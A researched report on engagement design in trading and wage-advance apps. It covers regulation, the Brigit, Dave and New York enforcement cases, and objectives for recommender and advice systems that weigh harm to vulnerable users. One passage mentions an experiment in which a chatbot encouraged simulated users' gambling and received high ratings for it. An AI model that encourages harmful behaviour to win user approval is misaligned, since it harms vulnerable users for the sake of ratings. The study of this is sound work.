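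Regulators had little information on whether engagement practices harmed users. IOSCO surveyed 30 authorities in 26 jurisdictions, and only three reported harmful activity involving these practices. Most kept no figures on complaints about them. Harm may be rare, or it may go unreported, because someone who loses money after an alert is likely to blame the market or themselves rather than the app.

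IOSCO also describes the Robinhood settlement as a case in which a conflict of interest harmed investors. That goes further than the Massachusetts order, which described customer losses only from outages. But IOSCO acknowledges that engagement practices can bring younger people into investing and teach them about it, and that more trading can make it cheaper for everyone to buy and sell.

### Changes in EU law

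A 2024 EU law banned payment for order flow, although a temporary exemption allowed it to continue in Germany until the end of June 2026. The ban removes one reason for brokers to encourage frequent trading, and it applies to all customers equally. Brokers can still earn more from active customers through spreads, currency charges and fees. In a later report on app-based brokers, IOSCO asks them only to consider how payment for order flow affects the prices their customers get.

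Since June 2026, EU countries have also had to apply rules against manipulative website and app design when firms sell financial services at a distance. These rules concern how a customer comes to agree to a contract, for example when opening an account. It is less clear how far they apply to a notification that suggests a trade months later.

The European Commission proposed a broader package, the Retail Investment Strategy, in May 2023, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states did not reach a provisional deal until December 2025. It mainly concerns costs, advice and marketing, so it could make investments cheaper for the average customer without doing much about compulsive trading.

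The planned Digital Fairness Act is more relevant to app design. The Commission has consulted on manipulative and addictive features and on personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then need to agree on the text, which usually takes more than a year. Until then, most of the EU's protection for vulnerable users must come from existing consumer and financial law, along with the AI Act's ban on some systems that exploit vulnerability.

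### A wider range of products

Apps are adding products while regulators examine features such as confetti and leaderboards. The new products could matter more than those features, since crypto and CFD use accounted for most of the difference in losses between high- and low-feature apps in the British data.

Not all of the new products are risky. In the FCA's survey, 11 firms planned to add products. Four planned to offer ISAs, which are tax-free savings and investment accounts, and four planned to offer personal pensions. Two planned to offer options, two futures and one crypto. None planned to add CFDs. A pension or a diversified fund in the same app could be an improvement for someone who has been trading single shares.

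In the United States, more of the attention has gone to short-term bets. Event contracts already bring in more revenue for Robinhood than shares, and binary options were approved in October 2026. Like an event contract, a binary option pays either a fixed amount or nothing. For example, a buyer might pay $40 for a contract that pays $100 if a share index closes above a certain level. If the index closes just below that level, the buyer loses the whole $40.

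British and American regulators disagree about such products. The FCA banned firms from selling binary options to ordinary customers in 2019. The argument for allowing them is that buyers know the most they can lose on each contract, unlike people who borrow to trade. A regulated market may also be safer than an unlicensed website offering the same bet.

A limit on the loss from one contract doesn't limit how many contracts a person buys. Someone who buys ten $40 contracts in a day can lose $400, and can do the same the next day. A typical user who buys one a month risks little. Protecting the frequent buyer would take a limit on total losses or deposits, or a check on whether they can afford to continue.

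The restrictions in the Massachusetts order would not do this. They apply to the broker, Robinhood Financial, but a separate subsidiary, Robinhood Derivatives, offers the company's event contracts. Even for the broker, the ban on notifications covers general messages that promote lists of stocks, so a message about a single contract could fall outside it.

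## Regulators' actions on lending apps

Regulators of trading apps mostly argue about what particular features do to customers, but US regulators of wage-advance apps also have to establish whether the product is a loan. If it is, the provider may have to obey interest rate caps and count tips and express fees as part of the cost of credit. Providers can't deceive people in either case, and the main federal cases, against Brigit and Dave, are about deception.

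### Brigit's subscriptions

Brigit offered "instant" advances of up to $250 to people living from one payday to the next, but only if they paid $9.99 a month. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of misleading them. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of the complaint, *FTC Alleges FinTech Provider Engaged in Dark Patterns*, about 1% of customers got access to the full $250 and about 20% couldn't get any advance.

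The FTC also alleged that Brigit made it hard to cancel. It said users with an unpaid advance could not cancel at all, so the company kept taking $9.99 a month from people already struggling to repay. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), Brigit allegedly refused other users' requests to cancel by email or chat, sent them through several pages of the app and then back to its website, made them choose a reason for leaving, and repeatedly displayed the buttons for staying more prominently.

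Brigit settled with the FTC, agreeing to pay $18 million for refunds, stop misleading people about the size, speed and cost of advances, and provide a simple way to cancel. It told Kiplinger that it vehemently denied the allegations (*Users of Fintech App Brigit to Get $18M in Refunds*). The FTC later sent more than $17 million to over 1.8 million people, about $9.50 each, or roughly one month's subscription, according to ConsumerAffairs' *More than $17 million going to users of cash advance app Brigit*. None of the terms the FTC announced limited the price of an advance or how often Brigit could offer one.

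A similar case against another app, Cleo AI, led to refunds of more than $15.8 million in October 2026, according to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026).

### Dave's tip screen

The case against Dave shows more about how a firm tests its prompts. The FTC sued the company in November 2024. The following month, the Justice Department took over the case, added Dave's chief executive, Jason Wilk, as a defendant and asked for civil penalties. The account below follows the Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2024), which Dave disputes.

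Dave advertised advances of "up to $500", but in the first 14 months of doing so, it offered new users that amount less than once in 45,000 decisions. More than three-quarters of the time it offered them nothing, and its most common offer was $25. Users who did not want to wait two or three business days for the money paid an express fee of $3 to $25.

After a user accepted an advance, Dave's app showed a smiling cartoon child surrounded by food, above a large green button labelled "Thank you!". Tapping the button added a tip, by default 15% of the advance. To avoid the tip, the user had to notice a smaller white button on a white background and then drag a slider all the way to the left. As the slider moved, the food around the child disappeared, and at zero an empty plate replaced the child. The app promised "15 Healthy Meals" for the default tip, but Dave gave charity 10 cents for each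 percentage point of the tip, or $1.50 in total. On a $200 advance, Dave would have kept $28.50 of the $30 tip.

Dave tested a version without the meals on some users. The share of new users who were charged a tip fell by about a third, and tip revenue fell by almost a quarter. An internal analysis recommended immediately showing the meals to everyone again. In another test, Dave skipped the first screen and took people straight to the slider. Fewer paid a tip, and the tips were smaller, especially when the slider did not mention meals either.

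These results come from real customers spending their own money, which is rare in the evidence on credit nudges. But Dave did not publish them. The Justice Department chose what to include, and it does not explain how Dave decided who saw which version or break the results down by income or debt. It alleges that Dave marketed the app to people it considered "financially vulnerable", so even the average user may have had little to spare. Dave employees had called the screen a "dark pattern", and one internal document recommended a "no tip" button, which the company did not add.

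Dave called the amended complaint "government overreach" and said it was based on inaccuracies, according to Banking Dive. The company also dropped tips and express fees for members who joined on or after 4 December 2024. It now charges $5 or 5% of the advance, whichever is higher, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Payday Loan App Dave Files National Bank Application*. On a $50 advance repaid in a week, the $5 fee equals an annual rate of 521%.

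This change lowers the price for some users and raises it for others. Someone who took a $50 advance, left the tip at 15% and paid for instant delivery used to pay at least $10.50 and now pays $5. Someone who declined the tip and waited for the money used to avoid both charges and now also pays $5.

The Justice Department was still pursuing the case in November 2026. Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a group that campaigns against such lenders, reports that a court found the government's claims of deception plausible, which lets a case continue but does not decide whether the claims are true. Dave has applied to set up a national bank, which would let it charge more than state interest rate caps allow. Two other high-cost lenders, OppFi and Enova, applied to buy national banks but withdrew after opposition from community groups and sceptical questions from regulators.

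### New York's suits against DailyPay and MoneyLion

In April 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued two wage-advance firms, DailyPay, which works through employers, and MoneyLion, which deals directly with workers. Her main claim was that they made loans at illegally high rates, though she also accused both of deceptive practices. She alleged that the rates often reached 750% a year and that the firms pushed workers to borrow again to fill the gap left by the last advance (Consumer Finance Monitor, *New York AG sues payday lenders MoneyLion and DailyPay*, 2025). One of the firms charged a $4.99 fee for each advance and allegedly pressured users to tip as well (Goodwin, *New York Attorney General Sues Two Companies for Alleged Usurious Payday Loans*, 2025).

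The state's most striking example is a worker in Syracuse who took nearly 500 advances from DailyPay. According to the Rockland County Business Journal, he paid an average of $2 a day for almost two years, which comes to about $1,400. He borrowed roughly nine times as often as the average user in the CFPB's data on employer-linked advances. The state chose this case to make its point, so the case is not evidence of how many people borrow that often.

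In January 2026, both firms asked the courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that their advances are not loans, Payments Dive reported. DailyPay has the stronger argument. It says workers are getting pay they have already earned, that it collects only from employers, and that workers owe nothing if the employer fails to pay. It also says it doesn't assess workers' creditworthiness. Both motions were still pending in April, according to Payments Dive.

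### Whether a wage advance is a loan

Courts have often rejected the industry's argument that its advances are not credit when the app deals directly with workers. NCLC's *Courts Reject Claims that Payday Loan Apps Don't Offer Loans* (2026) lists decisions from courts in seven states, covering 11 apps, that treat the advances as credit. One federal judge ruled in March 2026 that Brigit's advances are debt because users must repay them later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fintech Brigit Fails to Escape NY Earned-Wage Access Fee Lawsuit* (2026). But DailyPay told the New York court that no court had reached that conclusion about a service run through employers.

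The industry has also had some success. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the dismissal of most of the city's claims against the app EarnIn, on the grounds that the local financial regulator should first decide how to classify the product. American Banker's *D.C. appeals court hands favorable ruling to EWA fintech EarnIn* also reports that most states with laws on wage advances do not treat them as credit, though California, Maryland and Connecticut do. In September 2026, Colorado sued EarnIn under the state's lending laws (Pizzolato, 2026, *Colorado AG takes on EWA provider EarnIn*).

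Maryland has gone furthest in regulating tip prompts. It used to let earned wage access providers ask for a tip if the default was zero. Since 1 October 2026, it has banned them from asking for or accepting tips, and they must return any tip within seven days, according to Orrick's *Maryland enacts law to prohibit tipping in earned wage access* (2026). A state inquiry had found that residents paid over $35 million in fees on 5.5 million transactions between 2019 and 2024, or about $6.40 per transaction, according to the Maryland Department of Labor. EarnIn has sued, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Law360's *Fintech EarnIn Sues Maryland Over Tip Ban, License Delay*).

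### The CFPB's changes of position

The CFPB has reversed itself on both BNPL and wage advances. In May 2024 it issued a rule that treated many BNPL lenders like credit card issuers and would have required them to investigate disputed purchases, credit refunds to customers' accounts and send regular statements. A year later, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the rule. The rule had not restricted offers at the checkout or required lenders to check what people could afford, so its withdrawal matters less for people with too many instalments than for those disputing a faulty purchase.

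The CFPB reversed its position more sharply on wage advances. In July 2024 it proposed treating them as credit, including those offered through employers, and counting many tips and express fees as part of the cost. It never finalised the proposal, and in December 2025 it issued an advisory opinion that employer-sponsored programmes are not lending. MoneyLion and DailyPay both cite the opinion, although it fits DailyPay's business much better. The opinion also interprets federal law, while New York's claims rest on state law.

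### Rules on how apps offer credit

Other countries have written rules about the offers themselves. India's central bank issued its Digital Lending Directions in May 2025. A lender may not raise a borrower's credit limit without the borrower's explicit agreement on record. An app that works with several lenders must show all the offers that match a borrower's request, with each loan's amount, length, annual rate, monthly repayment and penalties. The app may not use deceptive design to push one lender's offer. Borrowers get at least one day to back out by repaying the loan and its cost up to that point.

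Australia restricts offers of higher credit limits more tightly than India does. Since July 2018, Australian credit card issuers have not been allowed to invite customers to take a higher limit, even if the customers had agreed to receive such invitations, though customers can still ask for an increase. An Indian lender can suggest an increase and apply it once the borrower taps "agree", which may be a weak safeguard against impulse.

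The UK set 15 July 2026 as the date for the FCA to begin regulating BNPL from third-party lenders. Under the new rules, these lenders must check that a customer can afford to repay, even on small purchases, and give key information before the customer agrees. Customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Interest-free credit that shops provide themselves remains exempt. The Consumer Duty applies to how third-party lenders present the credit, though the rules don't ban BNPL buttons at the checkout.

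The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026 and covers most BNPL and loans under €200. Each EU country implements it through its own law. Lenders must assess whether borrowers can repay. They may not grant credit that nobody asked for or treat a pre-ticked box as agreement. Advertisements must warn that borrowing costs money. Countries may also ban advertisements that stress how quick or easy it is to get a loan, a common selling point of lending apps.

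| What the measure does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Requires disclosure | The Brigit settlement; India's rules on displaying offers; the EU's warnings in advertisements |
| Requires affordability checks | UK and EU rules on BNPL |
| Limits prompts | Maryland's ban on tips; Australia's ban on inviting customers to raise their limits; the EU's ban on pre-ticked boxes |
| Caps the price | New York's usury law; the 36% federal cap on loans to US military personnel |
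| Gives people time to reconsider | India's right to back out for at least a day; the EU's right to withdraw within 14 days |

Few of these measures have been carefully evaluated, and the UK and EU rules on BNPL are too new to evaluate carefully. Disclosure alone may do little for people who borrow too much. In the Malawian trial, a lesson on fees and late payment slightly increased borrowing.

The case for limiting prompts is stronger. Dave's tests suggest that the design of a tip screen affects what people pay. Bord and colleagues simulated a ban on raising the limits of customers with long-standing card debt, and it did more good than harm. Australia's ban stops lenders from inviting any customer to raise their limit, not just those in debt, but people in debt can still ask for a higher one. Australian card debt fell after 2018, but the pandemic and the growth of BNPL make it hard to know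 whether the ban contributed.

The evidence that delay helps comes from Mexico, where borrowers waited before they got their money. The Indian and European rules instead let people cancel after the money arrives, when those short of cash may have already spent it.

### Whether strict rules push people towards worse lenders

Lenders and some economists argue that strict rules do not remove the need for money. If a legal lender can't charge enough to cover its risk, it turns people away, and they may overdraw their bank accounts, miss bills or borrow from illegal lenders. This does the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives, who are often the people the rule was meant to protect.

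Most of the evidence on regulators' actions comes from price caps. In January 2015 the FCA capped UK payday loans at 0.8% interest a day and limited total charges to the amount borrowed. In *High-Cost Credit* (2017), it estimated that the cap was saving 760,000 borrowers £150 million a year, or just under £200 each. It found no evidence that people turned down for payday loans had become more likely to use illegal lenders, though people may not admit to such borrowing in a survey.

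American studies of rate caps are less favourable. Illinois capped the annual rate on consumer loans at 36% in 2021. *Effects of Illinois' 36% Interest Rate Cap on Small-Dollar Credit Availability and Financial Well-Being* (Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, 2023) estimated that the number of loans to borrowers with poor credit fell by 44%, while their average size rose by 40%. Small loans cost nearly as much to process as large ones, so they are the first to become unprofitable under a cap. *Restricting Consumer Credit Access* (Zinman, 2010) found that after an earlier cap in Oregon, former payday borrowers turned partly to overdrafts and late bill payments, and were more likely than borrowers in neighbouring Washington to report that their finances had worsened.

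The British and American results can both be right because the UK cap was far looser. A 30-day loan of £100 could still cost £24 in the UK, compared with about $3 for a $100 loan under a 36% annual cap. Depending on its level, a cap can cut the highest charges without ending the market, or make small loans disappear.

The argument also applies to affordability checks, because they stop some people from borrowing. In the Nigerian trial, applicants whom the lender would normally have rejected reported better well-being when they got a loan. The argument is much weaker against a ban on preselected tips or on invitations to raise a credit limit, since anyone who wants the loan can still ask for it. The more likely harm from such a ban is that lenders replace the lost revenue with a fee everyone has to pay, as Dave did.

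Limits on repeat borrowing are stricter than a ban on prompts but less strict than a ban on loans. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied customers of a large US payday lender in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the rest predicted it correctly on average. Many were willing to pay for an incentive to stay out of debt, which suggests they knew they might lack self-control. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans left borrowers worse off, but limiting consecutive loans might help them by getting them to repay sooner.

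## Objectives that take unequal vulnerability into account

Most rules on trading and lending apps restrict what a firm may show, sell or charge, but its software can still maximise engagement within those limits. Another approach is to change the alignment target, meaning the outcome designers build a system to pursue, as opposed to the figure they can measure most easily. When some users are much easier to hurt than others, designers must decide how to weigh harm to a few people against activity from everyone else.

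A limit on average harm is not enough to protect fragile users. In the earlier example, a reminder leads 950 ordinary users to make one extra trade each, which causes 50p of harm per trade, and 50 fragile users to make ten extra trades each, which causes £8 of harm per trade. Average harm is £4.48 per user, so the reminder meets a limit of £5 even though each fragile user suffers £80 of harm.

### Subtracting each user's harm

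The software could instead weigh revenue against harm separately for each user. If e and h are again a user's extra trades and the harm from each, and r is the firm's revenue per trade, the score for sending that user a message is:

score = r × e − λ × e × h

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much revenue the firm will give up to avoid £1 of harm. If λ is zero, the software maximises revenue alone, and if it is one, the software gives £1 of harm the same weight as £1 of revenue.

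Suppose the firm earns £1 per trade, sets λ to 1 and can send only 100 reminders. An ordinary user scores 50p (£1 of revenue minus 50p of harm), and a fragile user scores −£70 (£10 minus £80). The firm therefore sends all 100 reminders to ordinary users, who make 100 extra trades and suffer £50 of harm. Targeting the users with the most uplift produced 550 trades and £4,025 of harm, so the firm gives up £450 of revenue to avoid £3,975 of harm.

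A firm may well not choose this on its own, because it loses the £450 and its users gain the £3,975. But if compensation or fines cost it just 12p for every £1 of harm, messaging ordinary users would be more profitable.

The firm doesn't need an exact figure for h either. Fragile users stay at the bottom of the list as long as each of their trades does more than 95p of harm, so an estimate of £8 could be much too high without changing who gets a message.

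This approach needs a separate prediction of harm for each user. The average harm per trade across all 1,000 users is 87.5p. If the software used that figure for everyone, a fragile user would score £1.25 and an ordinary user 12.5p. All 50 fragile users would then get a reminder, as they would if the firm ignored harm.

The way designers model harm can also make the penalty useless. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) analyses a system that maximises clicks minus λ times harm. In one version, harm becomes less likely as users click on more of the recommendations, so the policy that gets the most clicks is best at any value of λ. The assumption that more clicks mean less harm would be wrong for a trading app, where the harm can start with a click.

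This objective also allows serious harm when the revenue is high enough. If each trade earned the firm £9, as it might on a highly leveraged product, a fragile user would score £10 and an ordinary user £8.50, so fragile users would again rank first. And the firm has a reason to underestimate h, since lower estimates let it send more messages.

### A cap for every user

A cap on each user's harm rules out such exchanges. The firm maximises total trades, subject to:

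e × h ≤ C for every user

If C is £5, no fragile user gets the reminder, no matter how much revenue it would bring in. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes a similar rule, which requires a harm such as being denied follow-up care to stay below a set level in every group.

A cap does not count harm below it. A feature that did £4.99 of harm to every user would pass, although its total of £4,990 is more than the original reminder's £4,475. A firm could also get round the cap by testing features one at a time. Twenty features that each did £4 of harm to the same person would all pass, although they would do that person £80 of harm in total. To prevent this, the cap has to cover the combined harm from all of an app's features over a period such as a year.

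A fixed sum also matters more to some people than to others, so a cap could instead be a share of income, like the threshold Gathergood and colleagues used for large losses. The cap would have to apply to the harm a feature is likely to cause, not to every loss, because a sensible investor in a diversified fund can easily lose more than £5 in a bad month.

### A limit on harm to the worst-affected users

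Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst cases. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, applies it to experiments such as A/B tests, where it is the average effect on the worst-affected share of people. If H is a user's total harm (e × h) and α (alpha) is the share, then:

CVaR = the minimum, over all values of η, of η + E[max(H − η, 0)] / α

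The threshold η (eta) that gives the minimum is the level of harm at which the worst-affected share begins. The rest of the formula adds those users' average harm above that level. For the worst-affected 5% in the example, η is £0.50 and those users suffer another £79.50 each, so CVaR is £80.

The choice of share, α, greatly affects CVaR, which is £40.25 for the worst-affected 10%, £8.45 for the worst-affected half and £4.48 for everyone. A firm free to choose α could meet a £5 limit by setting it at 89% or more. Even with α at 5%, the rule limits average harm, so individuals can still suffer much more. If two fragile users suffered harm of £80 each and nobody else suffered more than 50p, the average for the worst-affected 50 would be at most £3.68.

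*Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses CVaR to train recommender systems to do better for their least satisfied users. It justifies this on the commercial ground that losing these users can threaten the business.

Measuring CVaR is difficult because nobody can observe what a feature did to any one person. Comparing the worst results in the two groups of an A/B test can miss harm to individuals. Suppose that without a reminder half of users would lose £10 and half would break even, and that the reminder reverses who loses. The two groups' results would look identical, although the reminder made half the users £10 worse off.

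Kallus estimates the average effect on people with similar characteristics, then averages those estimates over the worst-affected share. Some people will have done worse than others like them, so the true CVaR is at least as bad as this estimate. The method can therefore provide evidence that a feature harms a sizeable group, but it can't show that a feature is safe.

Kallus tested the method on data from a French experiment, imagining that the government moved job counselling from private agencies to a public one. The share of people back in work within six months rose by 1.22 percentage points overall, though the rise could have been due to chance. But for a group making up 56% of the total, the average effect was negative, at 90% confidence. Using only four characteristics instead of the full set, Kallus found no significant risk. A firm that records little about its users could get a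 similarly reassuring result.

Luck makes tail measures even harder to use in trading. Suppose a reminder affects nobody, and users' monthly results follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of £100. The 5% of users with the worst results will still lose about £206 on average. A limit on raw losses would block this harmless reminder, so the firm has to separate the reminder's effect from ordinary market swings.

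Software trained to reduce the worst outcomes can also give too much weight to errors in the data. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict reoffending from 5,049 records. Models trained with CVaR were less accurate than ordinary ones, on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 records that fitted worst, CVaR training worked well. They then deliberately mislabelled 20% of the remaining records, which hardly affected ordinary training but made CVaR training much worse.

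Zhai and colleagues address this by ignoring a small share of the worst cases at each step of training. In a trading app, those cases may be the people the objective is meant to protect. In the example, ignoring the worst-affected 5% would remove all 50 fragile users, and the greatest harm to any remaining user would be 50p. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) still lists sensitivity to outliers as an obstacle to using such methods in practice.

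### The best outcome for the worst-off group

A minimax objective judges each policy by the group it harms most. The firm chooses the policy with the lowest value of:

max over groups g of E[H | g]

Here E[H | g] is the average harm in group g. Machine learning researchers use the same idea to train models and call it group distributionally robust optimisation. Each training step gives more weight to the groups with the most errors.

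Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three tasks. In one, a model had to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy overall but 60.0% in the worst group. The new method gave 96.6% overall and 84.6% in the worst group.

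The method required the researchers to know which group each training photo belonged to and to stop the model from memorising the photos. A large network can learn every training example perfectly, which leaves no errors to rebalance. Without safeguards against memorising, the method barely improved results on the other two tasks. Even with them, small groups were a problem. In the bird task, accuracy for the smallest group, which had 56 photos, was 15.4 points lower on new photos than on the training ones, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

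The table applies the objectives to the reminder and to the plainer reminder from the earlier example, which leads every user to make 1.3 extra trades. It assumes revenue of £1 a trade.

| Policy | Extra trades | Average harm | Average harm, fragile users | Revenue minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reminder to everyone | 1,450 | £4.48 | £80.00 | −£3,025 |
| Plainer reminder to everyone | 1,300 | £1.14 | £10.40 | £162.50 |
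| Plainer reminder to ordinary users only | 1,235 | £0.62 | £0 | £617.50 |
| No reminder | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

A firm that maximises trades picks the original reminder, whether or not it limits average harm to £5. A firm that subtracts each user's harm, or caps it at £5, sends the plainer reminder to ordinary users only. A firm that uses minimax sends no reminder, because sending nothing harms nobody.

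A minimax objective therefore has to count benefits as well as harms, and even then it can give too little weight to the majority. Suppose an alert is worth £2 to each of 950 ordinary users and costs each of 50 fragile users 10p, and the firm must send it to everyone or no one. Under minimax, the firm would not send the alert, so ordinary users would lose £1,900 in benefits to save fragile users £5 in total.

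A rule that required equal harm in every group would be worse, because a firm could meet it by harming ordinary users more. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises such "levelling down" because it takes something from one group without directly helping the other. Minimax avoids levelling down between groups, but *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that it can still leave the worst-off individuals with less. A change can reduce a group's average harm while increasing the harm to its most vulnerable members.

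CVaR can protect groups that nobody has identified. Zhai and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than the smallest group's share of users, CVaR is at least as high as the average harm in the worst-off group. If average harm among the worst-affected 5% of users is limited to £5, it therefore cannot exceed £5 in any group that makes up at least 5% of users. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses a related measure to keep the worst group's losses low over many rounds, so that no group shrinks below a minimum size. Apps can lose groups in this way too, and fragile users who quit are no longer counted in the averages.

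Chatbots can be trained in a similar way. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) summarises a method that gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model fits badly and adjusts for group size so that small groups don't lose out. *TPO* (2026) also guards against errors in people's stated preferences and changes in what they ask. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this kind of training can make a model less useful on average, and that the preference data may be systematically wrong.

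An objective that prioritizes the worst-off group has to measure harm rather than ratings, because wrong preference data would be a serious problem. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, some simulated users gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their gambling. If those users were the least satisfied group, training for the worst-off group would teach the chatbot to encourage their gambling more.

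### What users endorse on reflection

A figure for harm in pounds leaves out what people think of their own trading. An app could ask users a few weeks later which trades they would rather not have made. If a is the number of trades a user still endorses and u the number they regret, the firm could maximise:

E[a − c × u]

The weight c is the number of endorsed trades needed to make up for one regretted trade. Suppose a fragile user endorses one of the ten extra trades and regrets nine, while ordinary users endorse 80% of theirs. If c is zero, only endorsed trades count, and the app still ranks the fragile user higher, with a score of 1 against 0.8 for an ordinary user. If c is one, the fragile user scores −8 and the ordinary user 0.6.

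Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing their answers with the time they actually spend. In their model, p, the chance that an item hooks the user, can be inferred from the difference.

The researchers see this gap as a way to judge how far to trust engagement figures, because surveys produce much less data than clicks. They do not recommend simply minimising it, since someone who never opens the app has no regrets. Another check is how satisfaction changes with session length. With the values in the earlier table and p at 0.75, the model predicts that users benefit most from three-item sessions, get almost nothing from eight-item ones and are worse off after anything longer. A platform that saw satisfaction rise and then fall could conclude that its content was valuable but hard to stop consuming.

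Regret is harder to interpret in trading because the result influences the answer. Users may endorse a reckless option trade that doubled their money and regret buying a sensible fund that lost money. Asking them before they know the result would help. Surveys also miss users who have quit, and they may have the most regrets.

A deeper problem with judging an app by what users come to think is that the app can change the users themselves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person's later self still supports what happened. A user who has become a habitual day trader may sincerely endorse every trade that led to the habit, so this measure could reward an app for creating it.

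The closest tests of these ideas come from outside finance. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that lets people reflect on their preferences while they scroll through a social media feed. Content that the tool's users had asked to see more of made up 49% of what they saw, compared with 20% for people who had to change their preferences outside the feed. The tool's users also rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not significant. One person in the comparison group forgot that the preference system existed, which suggests that a trading app should ask about preferences on the order screen rather than in a settings menu. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) tests recommendations that must first pass a filter, such as one designed to limit regret, but only on 250 simulated people planning trips around a city.

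### Financial advice and the user's circumstances

The same advice can harm one person much more than another. *SafeCRS* (2026) argues that the usual ways of making language models safe define safety the same way for everyone, and proposes training recommenders to respect each user's sensitivities.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for advice on money and health. They wrote 48 questions based on Reddit posts, such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in finance and healthcare supplied 72 profiles of imaginary people with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once with a profile. The table shows the average ratings for financial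 advice.

| Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The answers were the same in every column, so only what the judge knew about the user differed. The results for health advice were similar.

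In one case, a single father who earned $18,000 a year from gig work, had no savings and owed $3,500 on credit cards asked what to do with a small inheritance. The model suggested putting it in a savings account while he thought about it, then paying off expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues object to the first step because savings earn about 4% while card debt costs over 20%. If the inheritance covered the whole debt, a month's delay would cost him about $50. The greater danger is that he never pays off the debt, since the answer went on to discuss Treasury bills and several kinds of retirement account.

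Part of the gap comes from the judge's instructions, which allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. That could explain all of the higher ratings for users with low vulnerability, and up to one point of the drop of about 1.8 points for the most vulnerable. The researchers did not check the ratings against human experts, and they used only three profiles for each topic and level of vulnerability. The models are also more than a year old. The study is good evidence that a test without user details can miss risks, but weak evidence of how large those risks are.

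The models gave safer answers when given more information about the user. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts, such as income and debts, to each question. For highly vulnerable people asking about money, the gap between ratings with and without a profile shrank from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. People said they would probably mention most of the facts that professionals considered important.

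A model can be given a fact about a client and still make little use of it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the advice, and income had very little influence. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the facts more evenly.

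People's answers about risk are also inconsistent. In the US survey used in *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), 41% of people gave a different answer two years later. The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 of the households and changed only the answer about risk. The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, compared with at most 4 points when they repeated a question unchanged. The change averaged 20 points for people under 40 and 10 for those aged 60 or over. The study left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets and did not measure whether anyone came to harm.

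Bakshi and colleagues then told the models that answers about risk are unreliable. This made the advice steadier, but mostly by moving everyone's advice towards the middle. For people who had refused to take any risk, the recommended share of money in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. A correction that suits the average client can therefore expose the most cautious to losses they had tried to avoid.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, each client gave an answer that differed from an earlier one and then received a question about the change. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points, compared with 33.5 without the question. If the client confirmed the change, the advice still moved by the full amount. Real clients will be less clear than scripted ones, but a question takes little effort, and an app could include similar questions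 about debts or savings before suggesting a trade.

### Testing features by group

All of these objectives depend on data that an ordinary A/B test doesn't collect. Harm can take months to appear. For example, a loss in March may lead to an overdraft in April and a missed bill in May. A firm can measure this delayed harm by withholding the feature from a small random group of users for a year and comparing their losses, debts and bank charges with everyone else's.

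The firm then has to report the results by group, and the choice of groups can hide the problem. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 users in the example are under 35, and 30 of the 50 fragile users are among them. Average harm is £6.46 among the younger users and £3.15 among the older ones. A report by age would show this modest difference but not that anyone suffered £80 of harm. Groups based on debts or past losses would show the harm more clearly. But even in a well-chosen group, a feature can be beneficial on average and still leave many members worse off, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows.

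Small groups also give imprecise results. Suppose fragile users' monthly results vary by chance with a standard deviation of £200. With 25 of them on each side of the test, the margin of error is about £111, which is more than the £80 effect. Cutting the margin to £40 would take about 190 on each side. If fragile users make up 5% of all users, the test needs about 7,700 people. That would be easy for a large broker but impossible for a start-up with 5,000 customers. A firm that checks many groups will find some differences by chance, so it should choose the main groups before it sees the results.

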